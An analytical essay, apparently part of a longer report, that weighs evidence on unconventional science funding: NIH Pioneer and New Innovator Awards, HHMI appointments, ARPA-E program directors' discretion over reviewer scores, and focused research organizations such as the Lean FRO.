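Lal and colleagues recruited 94 experts to rate up to five leading papers from each investigator with a Pioneer Award, a matched R01 grant or HHMI funding. The experts could see the authors and journals but not which program had paid for the research. They rated the Pioneers' papers significantly higher than those of the matched R01 investigators for both impact and innovation, and their top-ranked sets of papers included none from the matched R01 investigators.

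Award size could explain part of this result. A Pioneer Award led to about 15 papers on average and a matched R01 to about eight, so the experts saw the best third of the Pioneers' papers but more than half of the papers from R01 holders. Even if paper quality followed the same bell curve in both groups, the best five of 15 would average about half a standard deviation higher than the best five of eight. Lal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the size of a matched R01 and its rating, but 35 grants is a small sample for such a test.

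The way the papers were chosen may also have favored the Pioneers. Of the 35 Pioneers, 26 picked their own best papers. NIH program officers picked the papers for only 12 of the matched R01s. The remaining papers were chosen with a formula based on citations and journal rankings.

With award size held equal, the Pioneers had no advantage over similar scientists in papers or citations. The expert ratings may reflect a real difference in quality, but Lal and colleagues didn't adjust them for the number of papers each grant produced.

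HHMI investigators did as well as the Pioneers or better. They published a median of 37 papers after their appointment, compared with 21.5 for the Pioneers, and experts rated their individual papers higher for impact. The experts found the two groups about equally innovative. HHMI investigators also had more money, roughly $960,000 a year including salary, compared with $600,000 from a Pioneer Award. Per dollar of NIH and HHMI funding, the two groups had similar numbers of papers and citations. This comparison is rough because Lal and colleagues had to use average HHMI budgets and leave out other funders.

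The unsuccessful finalists are in some ways the fairest comparison, since the NIH had thought them worth interviewing. After the decision, they published about as many papers as the Pioneers. In their summary, Lal and colleagues say the Pioneers had more citations per person than either the finalists or the matched R01 holders, but their own tests found no significant difference. The Pioneers did have a larger share of highly cited papers, with about 10% receiving at least 86 citations, compared with 3% in each of the other two groups. The test for this difference treats every paper as independent, so a few very successful laboratories could account for much of the gap.

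### New Innovator Awards

In 2007, the NIH added a similar award for younger scientists, the New Innovator Award. It goes to people within ten years of their final degree or medical residency who have not yet held a substantial NIH grant. Preliminary data are optional, according to NJIT's funding notice, *NIH Director's New Innovator Award (DP2 Clinical Trial Optional)*. The early awards were for $1.5 million in direct costs, about as much as a five-year R01, but the NIH paid it all at the start so that recipients could change their plans more easily.

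*An Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health Director's New Innovator Award* (Tinkle et al., 2016) compared 115 winners from 2007 to 2009 with 120 finalists who had scored well but received no award. The two groups published similar numbers of papers, had similar networks of co-authors, drew on a similar range of fields and did about equally well at winning later NIH grants, but the winners published in higher-ranked journals. In a survey, 41% of winners and 17% of finalists said a journal had featured their research on its cover. This was the only significant difference among 11 career questions, so it could easily be chance. Only 43% of winners and 30% of finalists agreed to take part in the survey.

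These results suggest that a promising young scientist who narrowly misses the award has about as successful a career as one who wins it. The award may still have affected the research. The finalists may have won money for safer projects, and a count of papers or grants wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Howard Hughes investigators

HHMI gives scientists more freedom than either NIH award. It employs its investigators while they continue to run laboratories at their universities. When Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied the program in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), appointments typically lasted five years and HHMI usually renewed them at least once. Investigators who lost their appointment received two more years of funding while they looked for other support.

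Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes from five foundations, who depended mainly on NIH grants. The ideal comparison group would have been scientists whom HHMI had considered and turned down, but the researchers had no information about them. Before appointment, the HHMI investigators had already published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

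To make the groups more alike, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors such as gender, type of laboratory, NIH funding and highly cited papers. They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment. Each remaining prize winner then received a weight based on the estimated chance, p:

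weight = p ÷ (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment has a weight of 1, while one with a 10% chance has a weight of about 0.11. The comparison therefore depends mostly on prize winners who looked like plausible HHMI investigators. Azoulay and colleagues compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. This removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, such as a lasting difference in talent, but not of a difference that was about to emerge, for instance if HHMI was good at spotting people ready to try something new.

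| Type of paper | Estimated increase from HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% |
| Top 25% by citations | 31% |
| Top 5% by citations | 55% |
| Top 1% by citations | 97% |

The estimated effect was largest for the most highly cited papers, although the 97% figure is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 23% to 215%. The two groups' output was similar for the first three years and began to diverge only four or five years after appointment, so an evaluation at the end of a three-year grant would have found almost no difference.

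If HHMI investigators take more risks, they should also fail more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "flop" if it ranked lower by citations than anything the same scientist had published before the appointments. HHMI investigators had about a third more flops than the weighted prize winners. But in the same kind of comparison they also published about 25% more papers overall, so most of the extra flops are what one would expect from publishing more. The two groups did not clearly differ in how many of their papers were in the bottom quarter by citations. The study therefore provides much better evidence of extra successes than of extra failures. Published papers are also a poor measure of failure, because many failed projects never lead to one.

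### Tolerating failure early and rewarding success later

Azoulay and colleagues explain their results with an economic model that one of them, Manso, developed. In the model, people can repeat a method that works or try a new one that will probably fail at first. Suppose a scientist has a 60% chance of good results in the first few years with the familiar method and a 20% chance with a new one. The new method could lead to something much more important later, but if the funder withdraws after a bad start, trying it cuts the scientist's chance of keeping the laboratory from 60% to 20%. If the funder overlooks early failure and rewards later success, the new method becomes more attractive, and the scientist still has a reason to work hard. Good feedback helps too, because the scientist can abandon a dead end sooner.

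HHMI's decisions broadly fit the model. About 16% of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost it at the second. The number of highly cited papers an investigator had produced did not predict the result of the first review. At the second, each additional paper in the top 1% by citations was associated with an increase of five percentage points in the chance of renewal. The samples were small, with only 71 investigators at the first review and 60 at the second.

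The renewal process also limits the pressure to publish often. Investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years but submitted only five for review, along with a short plan for the next five years. They then defended their work before a panel of eminent outside scientists. Azoulay and colleagues think this panel, together with HHMI's annual scientific meetings, gave investigators better criticism than NIH applicants usually receive.

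It's hard to tell how much any one of these features matters, because HHMI investigators receive them all together, along with a large budget and a prestigious title. Prestige alone probably doesn't explain the results, since related research found that an appointment did little to raise citations to the investigators' earlier papers. Money is harder to rule out, because HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues respond that papers per dollar is a poor measure of productivity if truly creative ideas are scarce. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show whether the extra top papers came from tolerance of failure or from a bigger budget.

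A funder therefore can't learn from the study what would happen if it made its existing grants longer and more flexible without making them larger. The New Innovator Award is closer to that case, and its winners differed little from the finalists. Lal and colleagues point out that fully isolating the effect of a program like the Pioneer Award would require assigning scientists to different types of grant at random.

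Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about expanding the HHMI model. Their results come from an elite group and may not apply to ordinary grant applicants. Detailed feedback takes a lot of senior scientists' time, and its quality might fall if a funder provided it to thousands of people.

### Judging the person instead of the project

The main objection to these schemes is that they mostly move measurability bias from the project to the person rather than removing it. A funder that can't judge an unusual idea looks at the applicant's record, and the easiest achievements to judge are highly cited papers, prizes and earlier grants.

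HHMI's choices in the 1990s support this objection. Universities nominated candidates, and HHMI's reviewers looked for a "big hit", a high-impact paper published without the scientist's former supervisor. In Azoulay and colleagues' data, each additional paper in the top 1% from a scientist's own laboratory was associated with a chance of appointment three to four percentage points higher, when the average chance was 16%. The Pioneer Award leaves more room for judgment because applicants can offer other evidence of creativity, but it still depends on the applicant's record, which the Austrian program hides from its first reviewers.

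Defenders of person-based funding reply that a strong record gives a scientist the freedom to work on something no panel would approve. Azoulay and colleagues cite Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH awarded the grant but advised Capecchi to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it, and within four years he had strong evidence that it worked. He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

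Capecchi's case shows that a panel can badly misjudge a project and still be right to fund the scientist. But he did this work on an ordinary NIH grant, and he later wrote that failure would have ended his funding. We also can't tell from one famous success how many other scientists ignored their reviewers and lost their laboratories.

Some broader evidence suggests that HHMI investigators used their freedom. After appointment, the topics of their papers overlapped about 10% less with their earlier topics than the prize winners' did, and were slightly newer to science. NIH reviewers also gave their R01 grant applications worse scores, averaging 178, compared with 162 for the prize winners, on a scale from 100 (best) to 500 (worst). Their ideas may have become too unconventional for a panel, but they may also have put less effort into their proposals because they already had HHMI's money,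 as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge.

The objection and the reply are both partly right because they concern different people. Suppose ten scientists have promising ideas that a panel would struggle to evaluate, and two of them have outstanding records. A funder that chooses people by their records can free those two from justifying their ideas, but it does nothing for the other eight. The approach works best in a mature field, where many people have proved themselves on work that others could judge. In a new field, or one where good work takes decades to recognize, a funder would have few such records to use.

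Even the two who are chosen have this freedom only until the award ends. A Pioneer Award can't be renewed, so its recipients need other support by the end of the fifth year. If they turn to R01s, they return to a system in which changing direction tends to hurt the chances of renewal. Someone with a very slow question may therefore feel pressure to produce something a panel can recognize by the fourth year. HHMI investigators have more time. According to Lal and colleagues, about 80% won reappointment, and they stayed for an average of 15 years.

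## Program managers who can overrule reviewers

DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, hires technical experts for a few years as program managers, who design funding programs and pick the projects. They make many of the choices about research that a Pioneer Award or a Howard Hughes appointment leaves to the scientist. DARPA funded early work on the internet and satellite navigation, and other funders have since copied its methods, including ARPA-E for energy research since 2009 and Britain's ARIA for AI safety.

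Most of the quantitative evidence comes from ARPA-E because outside experts score its proposals and its staff can then overrule them. Researchers can therefore compare the proposals the staff chose with those the reviewers scored highest. They can't do this for DARPA because its managers don't use peer review. These managers worry that reviewers mark down truly novel ideas, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), an outside review of ARPA-E's first six years.

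### From a technical target to a portfolio

At the time of that review, DARPA had nearly 100 program managers and about $3 billion a year. ARPA-E had about 15 program directors, as it calls them, and $280 million. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, describe how a director builds a program, with ARPA-E's 2010 program on electric-car batteries as an early example:

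1. A new program director chooses a problem and sets a technical target. The battery program asked for a complete system that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour. Lithium-ion systems then cost $800 to $1,200.
2. The director defends the plan in front of colleagues, whose job is to attack it, and ARPA-E holds a workshop with outside researchers.
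3. Applicants send short concept papers. Outside experts review them, and ARPA-E encourages some of the applicants to write a full proposal.
4. A second set of experts, usually about three per proposal, scores the full proposals and writes comments. Applicants can reply to the comments.
5. The program director recommends which proposals to fund, after weighing the reviews, the replies and their own reading. The head of the agency makes the formal decision and nearly always agrees. In the battery program, ARPA-E selected nine of 74 proposals. (Goldstein and Kearney elsewhere count ten funded teams, so one may be missing from their score data.)
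6. Each team negotiates a budget and milestones. The director then reviews its progress every quarter and can change the plan, extend it or recommend ending it.

Across all its programs, ARPA-E encouraged 19% of 10,227 concept papers and eventually selected about 5%, according to the National Academies. In programs with a specific target, it selected about 11%.

The battery projects included new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. Program directors want this variety because different approaches are less likely to fail together. Suppose three proposals for the same new anode each have a 20% chance of reaching the target, but they all depend on the same unproven chemistry and will succeed or fail together. Funding all three gives a 20% chance of a success. Funding one of them and two unrelated designs that each have a 15% chance gives a 42% chance of at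 least one success. A reviewer who reads six proposals can't see how risks overlap across the whole portfolio, and a ranking by score doesn't account for it. Some of the low-scoring proposals that directors pick may therefore be good choices only because of what else is in the portfolio.

### How far the directors departed from the scores

Goldstein and Kearney obtained the reviewers' scores for 1,216 full proposals submitted to 33 of these targeted programs between 2009 and 2015. Reviewers gave each proposal up to five points for its impact, technical merit, team and management plan. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals.

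Goldstein and Kearney then worked out which funded projects would have lost under a strict ranking by average score. The battery program selected nine proposals, for example, so its cutoff would have been the ninth-highest average score. They call a funded project below the cutoff "promoted". Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, which cost $393 million in all, 55% were promoted. The share was similar when they ranked proposals by their lowest score (52%) or highest score (47%).

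The directors' choices were still related to the reviewers' scores. If they had been unrelated, about 69% of the projects would have been promoted. When a project's average score was one point higher, its chance of selection was 19 percentage points higher, compared with 47 under a strict ranking. Directors and reviewers come from the same research communities, so they may have reached some of the same judgments independently.

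Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to pick those on which the reviewers disagreed. In a model that included both the highest and lowest scores, an extra point on the highest was associated with an increase of 16 percentage points in the chance of selection, while the lowest made no clear difference. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that directors look for proposals that some reviewer champions and don't mind if others object.

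The evidence for champions is weaker than it looks from those figures, because a proposal with a high top score usually has a high median score too. When Goldstein and Kearney added the median score to the model, the effect of the highest score fell to about 6 points and was significant only at the 10% level. The effect became larger and more significant when they dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, but in that smaller sample the general preference for disagreement was no longer significant.

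Wang found that a single high score does little to predict a rejected conference paper's later citations once the average score is known. ARPA-E program directors also have the reviewer's reasons and the applicant's reply, and they sometimes know the reviewer, so they could choose well among proposals that reviewers disagree on even if the scores alone don't help.

Several directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they disregarded the scores and read the comments instead. The researchers tested whether 15 words that reviewers might use about a risky idea predicted selection. After they controlled for the average score, only "creative" did. If one reviewer in three used it, the chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher.

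This finding is fragile too. Only 2% of reviews contained the word, and with 15 words tested, there was roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one would show an effect this strong by chance. "Novel" and "innovative" were about ten times as common and had no clear effect. The scores are good evidence that directors used their discretion, but there is much less evidence that they used it to find unusual ideas.

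### How the promoted projects turned out

Goldstein and Kearney next asked whether promoted projects did worse than others in the same program. They looked at whether each project had led to a paper, a patent application or market engagement, such as private investment, a new company or a product. They adjusted for award size and type of organization. The last three columns show the difference, in percentage points, between promoted projects and the others under each way of ranking.

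| Result | All projects | Promoted by average score | Promoted by lowest score | Promoted by highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper | 45% | −5.5 | −2.3 | +7.4 |
| A patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −14.0 | −4.7 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | +0.8 | +7.3 |
| At least one of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10.9 | +4.7 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 | −3.9 | +5.2 |

Only two of the 15 differences were statistically significant, one of them only at the 10% level. Both concern projects that would have missed a cutoff based on their lowest score. These projects were less likely to produce a patent application and less likely to produce anything on the list. A reviewer who strongly objects may have noticed a real problem, but one would expect one or two such results among 15 tests even if promotion made no difference.

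The other differences are too imprecise to show that promoted projects did equally well. For projects promoted by average score, the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point lower chance of a patent application to a 25-point higher one. The data also end only six years after the oldest projects began, and Goldstein and Kearney expect the agency's effect on the energy system to take decades. If promoted projects include both more failures and more big successes, a count of projects with at least one paper or patent would hardly show it.

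The study's main problem is that nobody can observe how the projects ARPA-E turned down would have done with its funding, and a bigger sample wouldn't solve that. When a director promotes a low-scoring proposal, a high-scoring one loses its place. To find out whether overruling the reviewers helped, one would have to compare the promoted projects with the ones they displaced. Goldstein and Kearney could only compare the promoted projects with high scorers that the director had also chosen.

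Data on funded projects alone can't show whether program directors improve on the reviewers' ranking. Suppose 42% of funded projects lead to a patent application, both among those the directors chose despite lower scores and among those with high scores. The directors improved on the ranking if only 30% of the rejected high scorers would have led to an application, but did harm if 55% would have. Discretion does sometimes make decisions worse. The National Academies cite a hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in which people whom managers hired despite low test scores stayed in their jobs for less time than people with higher scores.

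ARPA-E could fill the gap by reserving money in each program for a few randomly chosen high-scoring proposals that the director rejected. Even two per program would have given 66 projects across the 33 programs in the study.

### ARPA-E compared with other energy funders

The National Academies also compared ARPA-E with two older parts of the Department of Energy. The Office of Science pays for basic research, while the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) supports more applied work and mostly follows established technology roadmaps. The National Academies report these results:

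| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards that led to a paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards that led to a patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E led the Office of Science in papers because its awards were larger and slightly longer, and the lead disappeared after adjustment for these and other differences. Its lead over EERE remained. Patents are a poor measure of the Office of Science's work, since basic research seldom leads to them. The comparison with EERE is fairer, but ARPA-E also differs from EERE in the technologies it funds, the help it gives with commercialization and how closely it supervises projects. Any of these could explain the results, so the comparison tests the agency as a whole and can't isolate the effect of its directors' judgment.

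*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with more than 1,200 other young clean-energy companies. From 2011 to 2014, the ARPA-E startups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of the other companies (95% interval 1.5 to 3.2 times), adjusted for age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital. Rejected applicants patented no more than companies that had never applied, so the winners' lead doesn't just reflect the kind of company that applies.

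The directors may still have picked the more inventive applicants. Goldstein and colleagues can't separate this from the effect of the award, but either explanation would support the model, since directors are supposed to pick inventive companies. Directors may also have pushed their companies to patent because ARPA-E celebrates patents, which would reflect less well on the model.

The winners also had stronger records before they received any money. Of the funded startups, 56% already had venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected ones, and 56% had filed a patent, compared with 38%. Goldstein and colleagues don't know whether the directors relied on these records or on something correlated with them. But directors who are free to ignore easy signs of quality may still follow them.

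In business, the ARPA-E startups did better than the rejected applicants but had no clear advantage over other clean-energy startups in raising venture capital, surviving, going public or finding a buyer. With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. Its estimate for venture capital ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 times what similar companies raised. ARPA-E objected that the study left out startups that grew out of university research it had sponsored, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*. The objection is reasonable because the National Academies found 20 companies that had formed after an ARPA-E award, and all of them came out of universities.

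The National Academies concluded that ARPA-E "is not failing and is not in need of reform", and recommended that it keep giving its directors so much freedom. They thought it was far too early to tell whether the agency had transformed anything, and noted for comparison that magnetic tape took more than 40 years to overtake paper in information stored per dollar. Arati Prabhakar, then the director of DARPA, told them that an agency like hers has "no viable metrics for judging success". Goldstein and Kearney's work began as consulting for this assessment, so the favorable findings about discretion in the two publications rest largely on the same evidence.

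### One person's judgment

A program director's mistaken belief can affect a whole program. A director who wrongly thinks that batteries without lithium are hopeless may fund none of them, whereas a ten-person panel can outvote a member who thinks so. ARPA-E's directors differed in how much risk they wanted. Some deliberately mixed safe and risky projects, while others preferred risky ones throughout. They also differed in how far they departed from the reviewers. In the National Academies' analysis, the share of selected projects that would have been rejected under the reviewers' ranking ran from about 30% in one program to 91% in another.

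Variety among program directors helps applicants who can approach several of them, because an idea that one director dislikes may appeal to another. But ARPA-E had only about 15 directors for all of energy technology, and it held an open call for ideas outside its targeted programs only about once every three years. DARPA's offices accept such ideas at any time.

ARPA-E's main protection against a program director's poor judgment is argument among its staff. Program directors have to present their plans to colleagues and the head of the agency, and several former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a new idea was for nobody to challenge it. This works only if colleagues disagree about enough things. ARPA-E recruited its program directors mainly by word of mouth, and 29 of the 32 whom the National Academies studied were men. People who know one another professionally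 may well overlook the same problems.

Another difficulty with short terms is that projects often outlast the director who chose them. About 70% of projects had at least one change of director. On average this did no visible harm, and projects that changed directors were more likely to lead to a patent application. However, some of the National Academies' case studies raised the concern that a new director might lose interest in a project.

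Favoritism is harder to assess. Directors know their field because they have worked in it, which means that many applicants will be former colleagues, rivals or future employers. Of 16 directors who had left ARPA-E, 14 had gone to universities, companies or careers that combined several sectors, and two had stayed entirely in the federal government. If a director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director handles it. That rule covers formal ties but not a preference for a familiar way of thinking. Defenders of peer review value it partly because a group of outsiders is harder to corrupt or pressure than one official.

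The fixed term is supposed to help here too. An official in the Department of Energy's electricity office told the National Academies that long-serving managers there had built constituencies, which made robust debate harder. A director who leaves after three years has less time to build one and no career at the agency to protect by making safe choices. But a director who will soon need a job also has a reason to please potential employers. The National Academies judged that ARPA-E had stayed independent of groups seeking its money, but they reported no test of whether directors favored people they knew. The agency could test this by comparing how often directors select former collaborators with how often they select strangers with similar scores.

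### Milestones can bring the bias back

A director can fund a project that no panel would approve, but the project then has to show progress. The law requires ARPA-E's projects to have milestones. Some of these determine whether the work continues. Every quarter the director rates each project green if on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major ones and may not recover. The National Academies found that 55% of these ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red.

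*Know when to fold 'em* (2020), an earlier paper by the two researchers who studied the agency's selections, treats the staff's powers to abandon, shrink or expand a project as options. The option to stop is worth a lot when early results are informative. Suppose ten projects would each cost $3 million to finish and two of them will succeed. If the first $1 million spent on each shows which two, the funder can stop the other eight and spend $14 million instead of $30 million for the same two successes.

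Suppose that one of the two good projects starts slowly and looks just like the failures after the first $1 million. The funder stops it too and spends $12 million for one success, which is still less than the $15 million per success it would spend by finishing every project. But it has lost the project whose progress was hard to see, so measurability bias has returned after selection. Laboratory B, the pain researchers whose measurement doesn't exist yet, could win over a sympathetic director and then have nothing to report at the first few reviews. Its researchers might protect themselves by moving to a part of the problem that produces numbers sooner.

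The Howard Hughes investigators worked under nearly the opposite conditions from ARPA-E's researchers. Their output began to exceed the comparison group's only after four or five years, while ARPA-E's projects usually last no more than three.

In practice, ARPA-E's directors used judgment in applying the milestones. When a team missed one, the director tried to find out why and what the team had learned, and the two might then agree on a different target. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and many smaller changes went unrecorded. About a third of projects with a red rating had a better rating the next quarter. On average, ARPA-E increased budgets by $0.2 million and extended projects by half a year.

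The agency ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%, and almost all of those had a red rating at the end. The true cancellation rate is probably higher, because many of the 440 projects seem to have still been running. The National Academies call them all completed but elsewhere count only 234 completed projects. One program, on new semiconductor materials, canceled two of its 14 projects within two years. A low cancellation rate could mean that directors were patient with slow work or reluctant to admit mistakes, and it's unclear from these figures which is true.

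Supervision also takes up researchers' time. A team could deal directly with ARPA-E eight to ten times a year through written reports and site visits, and the National Academies recommended cutting back the written reports. They also warned against pressing the agency itself for quick successes. ARPA-E was so unsure of its next budget that it set aside the full cost of each project at the start. That uncertainty gives an agency reason to prefer results it can show to Congress.

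### When the model fits

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) argue that the model suits research that has a practical mission, involves a technology at an early stage, and is in a field where good ideas don't easily find support on their own. Each condition matches something a program director does.

The mission gives the director a way to choose between unlike proposals. A new anode and a new manufacturing process have little in common scientifically, but the director can judge both by whether they would help bring the cost of a battery down to $250 per kilowatt-hour. A funder that just wants good science has no such test. Goldstein and Kearney likewise caution that individual discretion may not suit an agency without a mission like ARPA-E's.

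The second condition is that the technology is at an early stage. The performance of many technologies follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off. Near the top of the curve, companies know what to improve and can pay for it themselves. Near the bottom, several approaches are plausible and nobody knows which will work, so it makes sense to fund a varied group and drop the failures. There must also be enough teams to choose from, as there were when 74 applied to the battery program.

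The third condition is that something is stopping good ideas from getting funded or used. The people who could solve a problem may not know one another, or investors may find the work too early and too expensive. In these cases, a program director can do more than choose projects. The National Academies summarize research by Erica Fuchs on one DARPA office, whose managers brought leading scientists together, paid separate groups to work on a common theme and had them present their results to one another. If researchers in a field already talk to one another and promising work is easy to fund, a director can add much less.

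A program's results also need someone to adopt them. The US military is a natural customer for DARPA's projects, and the agency can support a group of related technologies for decades. ARPA-E had about a tenth of DARPA's budget, and its projects had to win over electric utilities and other cautious companies. That may be one reason its startups didn't clearly do better in business than others, even though they patented much more.

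The need for a mission also limits how far the model can correct measurability bias. In the battery program, it was hard to predict which approach would work but easy to recognize success by weighing a battery, testing it and adding up its cost. Discretion helps with that kind of uncertainty, but it helps less when the purpose of the research is to find out what success would look like, because the director can't set a target in advance.

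Only part of Laboratory B's work can be specified in advance. A director could run a good program to build the missing instrument, with a required accuracy and several competing designs. The lab's larger question, what distinguishes pain that persists from pain that fades, has no such specification. A director could still fund that research on a hunch, but would have little else to judge it by after the first quarter.

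## Focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a temporary nonprofit that employs one full-time team to work on one design for years. Some research tools need this arrangement. An ARPA-E program director, by contrast, can pay several teams to try different batteries and drop the ones that fail.

### Useful work that earns nobody a promotion

Suppose 20 people, half of them engineers, could spend five years redesigning a machine that measures the proteins in cells to run ten times as many samples a day. Thousands of biologists would benefit. But a university laboratory would struggle to do this, because it relies on students and postdocs who need papers in their own names, and improvements such as a more reliable pump seldom lead to papers. A company could hire the engineers, but its investors would want it to charge for the result and stop competitors from copying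 it. In *Focused Research Organizations*, Wu (2023) describes the products in this gap as "neither profitable nor publishable".

FROs do release preprints, and Sam Rodriques, one of the two scientists who proposed the model, tells founders to publish early and often. But papers are a by-product, so judging FROs by their number of papers would undervalue their work.

Rodriques and Adam Marblestone set out the idea in a 2020 policy memo. They looked back on it in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group where both had been fellows. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that finds suitable projects, helps them raise money and sits on their boards. According to MIT, the first FROs were E11 Bio, which develops tools for mapping the brain's wiring, and Cultivarium,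 which makes more kinds of microbes usable in synthetic biology. By the end of 2025 Convergent had launched ten FROs.

### From bottleneck to exit

In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick explain how Convergent chooses and runs these projects. Convergent starts by asking scientists what their field can't do and why, and it supports fellows and workshops to work out what is missing. It discards anything that an existing laboratory, company or agency could do. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 suitable problems remain.

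Few researchers have a plan for an FRO ready, so Convergent also invites them to write one. A call with Britain's ARIA drew nearly 100 applications, and five founding teams went on to a six-month residency to develop their ideas. The aim is to launch at least one FRO in the UK, according to Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025).

A typical project has 10 to 30 full-time employees and a budget of $20–50 million over three to seven years. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a comment in *Nature*, allowed for up to $100 million over about five years. A budget of $35 million would cover the direct costs of ten Pioneer Awards, so a funder has to be fairly confident that the tool is worth more than what ten accomplished scientists would do with the same money. Convergent tries to raise as much of the budget as possible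 at the start, because a fast-moving team finds it hard to stop and raise more halfway through.

The *Nature* comment proposed setting milestones in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in the resolution of a measuring system. Many early FROs followed DARPA in setting numerical goals, but Marblestone and Gamick found these too rigid because nobody could forecast years ahead which intermediate results would matter. Measures borrowed from start-ups, such as revenue or the number of users, didn't fit either. Convergent now advises each FRO to keep one clear overall aim and a few go/no-go points that test whether the project's premise holds. The team revises its near-term goals several times a year.

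An FRO should also plan early for what happens to its tool after the organization closes. A permanent foundation might maintain it, a government might support it as a public service, or a company might sell it. A few FROs have turned into new nonprofits, and in late 2025 Marblestone expected the first major commercial spinouts soon. Rodriques treats the five-year limit as a guideline and would give a project three or seven years if needed.

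### What the first FROs have produced

The best-known result is in proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins. Marblestone and Gamick report that the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, one of Convergent's FROs, has described methods for running nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. In the interview, Marblestone says that FROs have improved the "cost-performance" of proteomics 27-fold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) later describes this as a 27-fold reduction in cost.

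These figures probably refer to the same work, but they aren't equivalent. Running 27 samples at once cuts the cost per sample by a factor of 27 only if machine time is the entire cost. If machine time is 80% of the cost and preparing each sample is the other 20%, the new cost is 20% plus one twenty-seventh of 80%, or about 23% of the old one. That roughly fourfold reduction would still be very useful.

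It is also hard to say how much of any improvement would have happened anyway. Marblestone and Gamick's own example of a transformative technology is DNA sequencing, where the cost of reading a million base pairs fell from over $5,000 to less than a penny in two decades. That averages about a 27-fold drop every five years, and it happened without an FRO. Few technologies improve that fast, but the institute's work should still be compared with where proteomics would have been by now without it, rather than with where the field started.

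Two other FROs have released large datasets. One released the largest map so far of which drugs act on which proteins, which could help researchers find new uses for existing drugs or explain side effects. The other released a global atlas of ocean alkalinity enhancement, a proposed way to remove carbon dioxide from the air by adding alkaline material to seawater. The atlas shows how efficient this would be in different parts of the ocean.

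Anyone can check that these datasets exist, which is not true of the results of many grants. However, "largest" and "global" describe only their size. It would be more informative to know how many drug developers changed a decision because of the map, or how closely the atlas agrees with measurements at sea, but Marblestone's account includes neither.

There seems to be no controlled comparison of FROs with another way of spending the same money. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments", but these experiments have no control group. A trial would also be very hard to run. By the formula for lottery trials, a trial with ten FROs and ten comparison projects could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations or more, which is huge. A cheaper check would be to ask outside forecasters, before an FRO starts, how much its field will improve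 without it, and later compare the FRO's results with the forecast. This would be far from perfect, but better than assuming that the field would not have improved at all without the FRO.

### How much credit for Lean?

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 45% of them (about 325) came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language.

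The Lean FRO maintains the Lean language. Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded it in 2023 with philanthropic money, and the Lean FRO (2023) announced a five-year mission to make Lean self-sustaining. It planned to make the language easier to use, improve how it handles big projects, and automate more proof steps. According to its slides, by 2025 it had about 20 people and new funding from Alex Gerko, the founder of a trading firm.

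In the interview, Marblestone lists among the FROs' successes that they "built software that has underpinned new industries like AI for math". But de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, ten years before the FRO. Marblestone and Gamick's article more carefully says that Convergent identified Lean as a useful platform. By then Lean already had Mathlib, a large library of checked mathematics that its users had written, which was probably a big part of its appeal to AI companies. Those companies then paid to train models that could write Lean. The FRO is also not de Moura's only employer. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) notes that he is both the FRO's chief architect and a vice president at Amazon's cloud computing business.

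The FRO's credit depends on how much worse Lean would be, or how many fewer people would use it, if the FRO had never existed. Nobody has measured this. Comparing Lean's use before and after 2023 wouldn't help much, because AI models learned to write proofs during the same years. Without the FRO, AI companies might have paid for the maintenance themselves or switched to a rival language. The FRO seems to deserve little credit for Lean's strong position in 2023, but much more for keeping the language reliable as its use grew.

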